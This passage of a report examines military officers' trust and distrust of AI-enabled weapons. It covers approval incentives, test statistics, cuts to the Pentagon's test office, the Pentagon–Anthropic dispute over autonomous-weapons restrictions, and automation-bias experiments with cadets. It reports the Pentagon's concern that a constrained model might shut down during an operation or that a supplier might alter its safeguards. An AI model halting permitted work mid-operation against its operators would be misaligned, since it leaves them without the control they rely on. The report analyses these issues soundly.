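If career concerns lead officers to approve weapons they distrust, officers who must deliver a weapon by a deadline should approve it more readily than equally doubtful officers who have no deadline. A fair test would give both groups the same evidence, because a programme manager and an independent tester normally know different things. This explanation fits the 2023 survey poorly, because the officers were rating technologies in invented scenarios and had no weapon to deliver.

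### When each signer relies on another's check

Specialists have to rely on one another. A lawyer who reviews an interceptor cannot repeat its radar tests, and the engineer who ran them may know little about the law of war. But each person may examine the weapon less carefully because others will examine it too.

Suppose three people review the interceptor, and each has an 80% chance of noticing a serious fault. If they work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other two are checking, and has only a 30% chance of noticing the fault, all three will miss it about 34% of the time. That is worse than a single careful reviewer, who would miss it 20% of the time, even though the extra signatures make the approval look safer.

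The ban on repeated safety reviews could have a similar effect. It saves time when the earlier review was sound, but an error in that review can carry over into every later approval of the same system for the same use. The exception for material changes helps only if somebody notices that a change creates a new risk. An officer who signs a form at the end of a long process may also feel little responsibility for what others wrote in it, which is where Wong and Gerras's point about distance applies.

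Researchers could test this explanation by giving officers the same file on an AI-enabled weapon and telling only some of them that another expert will check it. If the explanation is right, those officers should ask fewer questions and approve the weapon more often, without trusting it more. Wong and Gerras did not study shared approvals, so their work supports this explanation only indirectly.

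### Silence among officers who share the same doubts

Officers may also approve a weapon because nobody voices the doubts many of them hold. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view, usually because of social pressure. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not.

Suppose seven of the ten officers on a panel doubt an autonomous drone. Each doubter would speak up if at least three others seemed to agree, but each believes that only one other does, so nobody speaks. Each doubter takes the others' silence for confidence, and the panel recommends the drone unanimously. An anonymous written poll before the meeting would have shown the seven that they were the majority.

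Wong and Gerras found a different problem, which they call "mutually agreed deception". Many officers who received false reports knew the reports were unreliable, often because they had once written similar ones. Since both sides knew what was going on, pluralistic ignorance was not the main problem, and an anonymous vote would have told them little new. As one reader told Army Times, "No one wants to tell the boss no." Officers needed a way to report a shortfall without harming their careers.

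Officers' silence about their doubts is a more plausible explanation for what happens in an approval meeting than for the survey's results. An officer who wanted to hide doubts about AI would have reason to overstate both trust and support, yet the officers gave low trust ratings. Still, some may have felt free to admit distrust as long as they backed the technology, which would produce the gap between trust and support that Lushenko found. He does not report asking officers what they thought their colleagues believed. A future survey could ask them to rate their own trust and then guess the average rating in their class. Guesses well above the true average would show that officers overestimate one another's trust.

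## Can testing and contracts settle an officer's doubts before a weapon is bought?

Testing can settle some of an officer's doubts, mainly those about how often a weapon fails in conditions that testers can reproduce. It is less able to settle doubts about an enemy who adapts or software that will change after the purchase. A contract can help with those doubts by giving the buyer test data, a right to re-test and a chance to stop buying. But in 2025 the Pentagon halved the staff of the office that independently checks its operational tests, and in 2026 it excluded a supplier that refused to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons.

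### What the two kinds of test show

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design meets its technical specifications, usually under controlled conditions, and fix the faults they find. In operational testing, typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions, which also shows whether it will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog group POGO.

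A weapon can pass a technical test on a range and still fail a trial with soldiers. For example, a gunsight that uses AI to label approaching drones might get 95% of them right on an instrumented range, but soldiers in gloves might take eight seconds to confirm each label, by which time the drone has flown past. The range results would be more useful to an officer who doubts the software, and the soldiers' trial to one who doubts that tired soldiers can use it.

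Learned software is harder to test than older kinds because engineers train it on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. Nobody can easily inspect the patterns it picks up, so testers have to rely mostly on trials to find where it will fail.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has the same probability of failure, p, in every trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set an upper bound at the failure rate that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance:

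(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 950 |
| 300 | About 1% | 99 |
| 600 | About 0.5% | 50 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |

The weapon's true failure rate may be far below the bound. After 300 trials without a failure, testers know only that a rate above 1% would probably have produced at least one. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

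Colonel Okafor, the invented officer choosing an interceptor to defend her base against drones, would prefer her old gun if the interceptor hit more than one friendly helicopter per 200 drones (0.5%). Bringing the bound down to that level would take 600 clean trials. Showing that the rate is no worse than the testers' own estimate of one helicopter per 1,000 drones would take 3,000. If each live trial cost $20,000, the 600 trials would cost $12 million and the 3,000 trials would cost $60 million.

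### Why the bound lapses away from the test range

The calculation is valid only if the failure rate is the same in every trial and every later use. If battlefield conditions change that rate, a test record with no failures bounds only the failure rate under test conditions.

Suppose the interceptor completes 600 trials without hitting a helicopter, but a helicopter was nearby in only 30 of them. The other 570 don't measure this risk. When a helicopter is near, the 30 relevant trials put an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of hitting it for each drone that arrives. If half the drones at Okafor's base arrive at such times, the bound is about 5% per drone overall, which is ten times her limit. If all 30 trials took place in clear weather, they set no bound on the risk in dust.

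Repeating a trial may also add less evidence than it seems to. If testers fly ten scenes 30 times each, and the software responds to each scene in nearly the same way every time, the test is closer to ten trials than 300, and the bound for ten is about 26%.

The number of trials grows quickly as testers cover more conditions. Three kinds of weather, by day and by night, with and without jamming, make 12 combinations. Bounding the failure rate near 1% in each would take 3,600 trials in total without a failure, or 180 days at 20 trials a day. If the supplier updates the software every 60 days, testers will have flown only a third of the trials before the first update, all on the old version. Those results are still useful if the change is small, but retraining can alter behaviour the engineers did not mean to change.

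An enemy makes random testing even less informative. A classifier might fail to recognise vehicles with a rare paint pattern that appears on one vehicle in 1,000. In 3,000 random trials, it would fail about three times. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint every vehicle that way, and the failure rate approaches 100%. Testers can employ specialists to look for such weaknesses first. Finding none is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the specialists' skill and how long they had, and the search gives no figure like 3/n.

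### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's operational testing office independently reviews the armed services' own tests. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). POGO reports that Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

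Hegseth gave two main reasons for the reorganization in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and that he expected to save $300 million a year.

That October, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" and warned that they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025). Some former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Others expected faster fielding but less independent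 oversight (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut leaves fewer people outside the service who can notice that only 30 of 600 trials involved a helicopter. That matters most to an approver who doubts a test report but has no staff to check it.

The test office also appears to be watching fewer programmes. Senator Warren's office objected that the Pentagon had dropped the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters, from the list of programmes whose operational tests the test office oversees. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the test office. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons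 faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the test office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of programmes on a faster buying route, but Hegseth cut its staff the following year.

### What auditors found about testing and buying AI

In December 2025, GAO examined the Pentagon's testing policies and recommended that programmes involve testers when they first plan a purchase, test in repeated rounds with the help of digital models of the weapon, and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

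MeriTalk reports that these practices were largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of them. Soldiers could therefore have few chances to raise doubts about an AI-enabled weapon bought as an ordinary major programme before its operational test. By then the design is harder to change, and GAO notes that programmes have blamed delays partly on problems found in testing.

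In a separate review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. It found that officials needed to collect lessons from each purchase systematically so that others could use them, and all four agencies agreed to do so. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that agencies had struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation. Under White House guidance, agencies should test AI before awarding a contract and keep monitoring it, using test data that the supplier cannot see. Otherwise, a supplier could tune its software to the test.

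Buyers also have to secure the right to use the data. Officials working on Maven, the Pentagon's main project for bringing AI into military work, told GAO that they struggled to judge which rights they would need to keep future competition open. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials could not share some of a mapping model's outputs with federal and state partners because the contract had not given them the rights. An Army officer who asks to see why a supplier's classifier mislabelled a truck could face the same obstacle.

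### When soldiers' doubts changed a purchase

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that overlays maps and thermal images on a soldier's view, is a useful case because officials measured what its users thought, although it is not a weapon. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste that money on a headset that soldiers might not want to use. Programme officials had surveyed soldiers without defining a minimum level of acceptance, which Army policy did not require.

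The test office then reported that soldiers in a 2022 operational test had suffered headaches, nausea and eye strain, and that their acceptance of the headset remained low. Congress refused most of the $400 million the Army had requested for more headsets and allowed $40 million to develop a better version.

The soldiers' low acceptance reflected discomfort and poor design as well as distrust of unreliable equipment. This low acceptance affected the purchase because an outside office recorded it and Congress could withhold the money. If the Army alone had seen the survey results, it could have continued buying.

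### When the supplier has the doubts

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" term to every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

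Anthropic's chief executive defended the refusal publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability. The statement gives no failure rate, so an officer in Okafor's position could not have used it to compare Claude with an alternative.

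The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having a say over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Officials said the military already did not permit the disputed uses and kept humans in the loop for lethal decisions, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

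If humans do approve every lethal decision, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have had little effect on the Pentagon in early 2026. But Directive 3000.09 does not require that approval, and the practice could change. Anthropic and the Pentagon were largely arguing about who would decide when it changed.

Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a supporting memo that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

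More testing could have addressed Anthropic's doubts about the model, but not the Pentagon's doubts about the supplier, because tests cannot show what a supplier will do to a later version.

### The courts' rulings so far

Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military deployed it. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

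On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It read the broader of the two laws to cover anyone who can manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using a model "trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

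Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's earlier appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October.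 A defence bill that Congress was discussing in July would bar the government from designating a US company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

If the ruling stands, suppliers may become less willing to tell the military what their software cannot do, but they need not, because the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. A contract could require the supplier to tell officers about every condition in which it knows the software is unreliable, while leaving decisions about use to the military. This would not satisfy a company that objects to autonomous weapons on principle, or that expects the military to ignore the warnings.

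### Asking users to concur before fielding

The Pentagon's safety standard already requires a users' representative to agree to the more serious accident risks. The services could extend this to performance by asking the soldiers in an operational test whether they would take the weapon into combat, and by deciding before the test begins what share of them must say yes.

Results from small groups would often be inconclusive. If 28 of 40 soldiers say yes, the share is 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true share could be above or below a required 60%. Larger groups would take more soldiers away from other training. The services could require a written explanation from the approver when the share is low, instead of making the threshold binding.

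Simulators could give users more experience before they answer. Defense News reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers simulations and exercises key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters. Pilots can meet many more failures in a simulator than in the air, at little cost. But the trust they gain will match the real aircraft's reliability only if the simulated one fails in the same ways.

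### Buying in stages

A staged contract lets the military buy a few weapons, use them, and then decide whether to buy the rest. Suppose Okafor's service wants 1,000 interceptors at $100,000 each, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault that would make them useless. Buying all of them at once would cost $100 million, with an expected loss of $20 million.

If the service buys 100 first and the fault shows up in use, it loses only $10 million. The supplier charges 10% more for the remaining 900 because the order is uncertain, which adds $9 million if the weapons work. With a 20% chance of a fault, the expected cost of buying in stages is $2 million in losses plus $7.2 million in higher prices, or $9.2 million. Staging is cheaper than buying all 1,000 at once whenever the chance of a fault is above about 9%.

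This leaves out the bases that go without interceptors while the first 100 are evaluated, which may matter more than the money during a war. Buying in stages also works only if officials are willing to stop. Once units have trained on the weapon and a factory has hired workers to build it, cancelling is harder than it appears from the contract.

### Access to test data

An approver who doubts a summary score can learn more from the individual trials behind it. Okafor would want to know how many trials involved helicopters, in what weather, and with which version of the software. The buyer has to secure access to those trial records in the contract before awarding it, while it can still choose another supplier.

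Suppliers will charge for data on when their software fails, and some will refuse to reveal how it works. If the data leaked, it could also show an enemy how to defeat a classifier. The military could limit the full list of failure conditions to testers and approvers, and give operators the parts that affect their missions. Operators would then know, for example, not to rely on the classifier's labels in dust, without knowing which paint pattern fools it.

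### Re-testing after updates

Repeating 300 live trials at $20,000 each would cost $6 million per update, or $72 million a year if updates were monthly. Testers can save most of that by running recorded sensor data through the new version instead. This quickly shows whether old errors have returned, but not how people or enemy drones would react to the weapon's new behaviour. Adding 30 live trials would cost $600,000, but even if the weapon passed them all, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

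The buyer could instead refuse updates and keep the version that passed. The original trial results would still apply, but known faults would remain and the enemy would have more time to find new ones. A middle course is to decide how much testing each update needs by what it changes. A new map display might need only a check on recorded data, while retraining the part that recognises targets would need live trials. Somebody other than the supplier should make that decision, since the supplier saves money whenever an update counts as minor.

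Okafor could also keep the tested version running at her base until the new one passes its tests. The contract would have to require the supplier to support both versions in the meantime and to restore the old one quickly if the new one fails.

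## Does distrust make operators more careful when they use the system?

Distrust makes operators more careful only if they have time to check the system's output and some idea of when it fails. Without these, they may follow advice they doubt or reject correct advice. In an experiment with West Point cadets and young members of the public, participants' general trust in AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice.

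### Why operators use systems they doubt

Suppose Major Ellis, the invented officer whose drone labels vehicles as military or civilian, receives 60 labels an hour. Checking a label against a second camera takes two minutes and always reveals any error, so she can check 30 an hour. As before, half the vehicles are in dust, where the classifier gets 40% of labels wrong instead of 10%. She can expect 15 errors an hour, 12 of them in dust.

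If Ellis distrusts every label equally and checks 30 at random, she finds 7.5 errors on average. If she knows that dust is the problem and checks only the labels affected by dust, she finds 12 with the same effort, because her distrust is specific.

The default determines what happens to the 30 labels she doesn't check. If the system acts on every label she has not rejected, it acts on the remaining errors too. If it waits for her consent, it does nothing about those vehicles, some of which may be enemy missile launchers. Her doubts about the classifier are the same either way, so the choice of default affects the result more than they do.

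AI can also produce more output than officers have time to check. ExecutiveGov reports that in a US Air Force experiment, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours. Commanders need only one good solution per problem, but to find it quickly they may have to rely on the software to rank the options, even when they doubt its rankings.

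Requiring a person to approve each action does not solve this. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that having a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, and that human intervention sometimes makes matters worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the safest angle, so the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but watch closely. A pilot who distrusted the computer and took the stick would be more likely to crash.

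One experiment did not find that time pressure made people rely more on AI. In the preprint *Split-Second Decisions*, military cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to bomb a position. The AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. AI support made participants more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but a tighter time limit did not increase this effect. Time pressure may matter more when errors are subtle, because an obvious error takes little time to notice.

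### When people cannot check the advice

People seem much easier to sway when they have nothing to check the advice against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Each participant saw eight images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

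The participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. These figures imply that they changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

People who switched to the robot's answer rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before hearing it and 48 afterwards, so many followed the robot while unsure that it was right. Trust still played a part, because people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers.

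Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked participants to choose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield situations, with or without AI that analyses images. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that the AI had no significant influence in straightforward situations where people were confident in what they saw. The two tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that people's ability to check for themselves explains the difference in results.

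### The nine-country study

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on a larger scale, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then completed ten timed rounds, the last five harder than the first.

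In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both, and they chose at random whether its advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, and that people who know more learn when to question an algorithm. But the percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean worse decisions.

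General distrust also did not make people more discerning. Participants who trusted AI more than the median were substantially more likely to follow an algorithm if the researchers described it as well tested. This description made less difference to those who trusted AI less. An operator who dismisses all AI may avoid some bad advice, but will also miss evidence that a particular system works.

### The West Point experiment

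For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in May 2025 to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or under and had attended university.

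The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice. Participants in these rounds could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, so they had a way to tell when the AI was wrong.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
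| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Average rate of changing answers, in the comparison of advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, and the public in 143 of 1,592. Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjust for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They are the better guide to what happens when a system fails. By either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

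The cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures, but neither set separates good changes from bad ones. The first, 14% against 23%, is the share of all answers that people changed after hearing from an AI or a human. The second, 6.5% against 11.6%, comes from the comparison of different advisers, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why these figures are only about half as large.

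### Did cadets and the public reject right advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were about equally prone to algorithm aversion, since both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45% of rounds. This is doubtful, because they report 229 such rejections by cadets in 516 rounds. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, or 258, so the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations.

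More likely, many of these cadets already agreed with the AI. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and did not change theirs would seem to have rejected the advice. If cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, they would have started with the wrong answer in only about 60 of the 258 rounds.

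The researchers write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which would have excluded such cases. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The researchers report 516, almost all of them, whereas a filter for disagreement should have removed about half.

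The experiment therefore gives good evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often, but little evidence of how often either group rejected correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes. Operators who follow less wrong advice are more careful only if they do not also reject too much good advice.

### What the cadets believed about AI

The cadets' trust scores don't show how much their beliefs about AI differed from the public's. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points. Cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI dangerous.

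Cadets nevertheless scored slightly higher than the public on the overall index because it combines seven statements, several of which have little to do with reliability. Cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, and less likely to call it sinister. Someone can hold all of these views and still expect an algorithm to misidentify aircraft. The statement about accuracy is therefore a better measure of trust than the index.

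The study does not show that doubts about accuracy protected the cadets from following wrong advice, because the cadets also differed from the public in training, knowledge and skill at the task. Researchers could test this by comparing cadets who doubted AI's accuracy with cadets who did not. The index as a whole did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had allowed for the other differences.

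Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but only 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The young public sample changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

Responding to evidence of testing is a sensible part of calibrated trust. In this experiment, however, the advice was right about half the time regardless of how the system was described. A cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft alone would have done best by ignoring the adviser. The cadets' low rate of changing answers therefore suited the task, but they could not have known that.

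### Limits of the comparison with the public

The cadets may also have done better because many members of the public did not understand the task or try hard at it. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who cannot identify the aircraft have little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

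West Point selects its students, and those who volunteered for the study may have been more interested in AI than those who did not. The academy's teaching may have helped, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of teaching from the effect of selection.

The public took part in the experiment in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology. But young people could have learned from three years of using chatbots to rely on AI more, or to notice its mistakes. Repeating the experiment with a new public sample would show which of these happened.

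The cadets' results may also not apply to commanders. A colonel has more experience, but may have learned less about AI and may face pressure from superiors to use a particular system. The experiment tested only one kind of automation bias, accepting a wrong recommendation. It did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which may be the greater danger for a crew watching a radar screen.

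The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, because the researchers did not train anyone. Horowitz, who also worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told Defense One more cautiously that the study suggests training "could be effective". He added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of average military training today.

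### Responsibility and advice about killing

An operator who feels less responsible for a decision may have less reason to check the advice behind it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues asked military cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one.

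The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult situations. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, rose in the morally difficult situations. Researchers often measure agency by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because people tend to perceive a shorter interval when they feel they caused the result. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used this method with military trainees.

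The two measures need not conflict. A cadet may feel strongly that pressing the button caused the strike and still think the AI shares responsibility for choosing it. Salatino and colleagues do not report measuring whether cadets who felt less responsible checked the advice less carefully. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants also felt less responsible when working with AI, but they appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made errors.

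Human advisers can have a similar influence. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced an imagined choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked them again.

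### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them, and the captain had only minutes to decide whether to fire.

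Recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but the crew did not act on this information. Kahn and colleagues describe the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

The Navy's own account is more complicated. Aegis tracked the aircraft and displayed its altitude and transponder signals, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Some of the crew reported that it was descending when the system's data showed it climbing. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

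The crew may therefore have trusted Aegis in general and still failed to use what it displayed. Distrusting the system more would not have helped, since its data were right. They needed to question one another's reports and recheck the altitude, which is difficult for a crew that expects an attack, even with a reliable display.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. In April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

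The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether it was attacking them. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising general threats rather than the particular threats in Iraq or spotting false alarms.

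A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that crews operated the Patriot largely automatically and were trained to trust its software. This made sense against a mass missile attack, when a crew might have no time to examine each target. In Iraq, however, there were far more friendly aircraft in the sky than enemy missiles.

Suppose, for example, that 40,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles pass a group of batteries. The system recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It raises ten alarms for missiles and four for friendly aircraft, so 29% of its alarms are false. A crew that knew only the error rate of one in 10,000 would trust an alarm far too much.

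General distrust would have been dangerous too, because a crew that ignored every alarm would have spared the four friendly aircraft but let all ten missiles through. Crews needed to know the signs of a false alarm, such as a track that matches a friendly flight path, and they needed time to look for them. A human decision to fire did not protect the Tornado, because the crew had learned to accept the system's classification.

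### What training can change

The US Air Force debated this problem in 2026 as it prepared to use AI agents, software that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that experts worry enemy AI agents may be fast and reckless because they lack the same oversight.

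Political and military leaders have given airmen contrasting advice. In May, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall compared machines with human operators and said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Both could be right about different tasks. A pilot may be wise to leave a carrier launch to the computer but unwise to let it decide which building to bomb. Airmen cannot tell from a slogan in favour of trust or distrust which kind of task they face.

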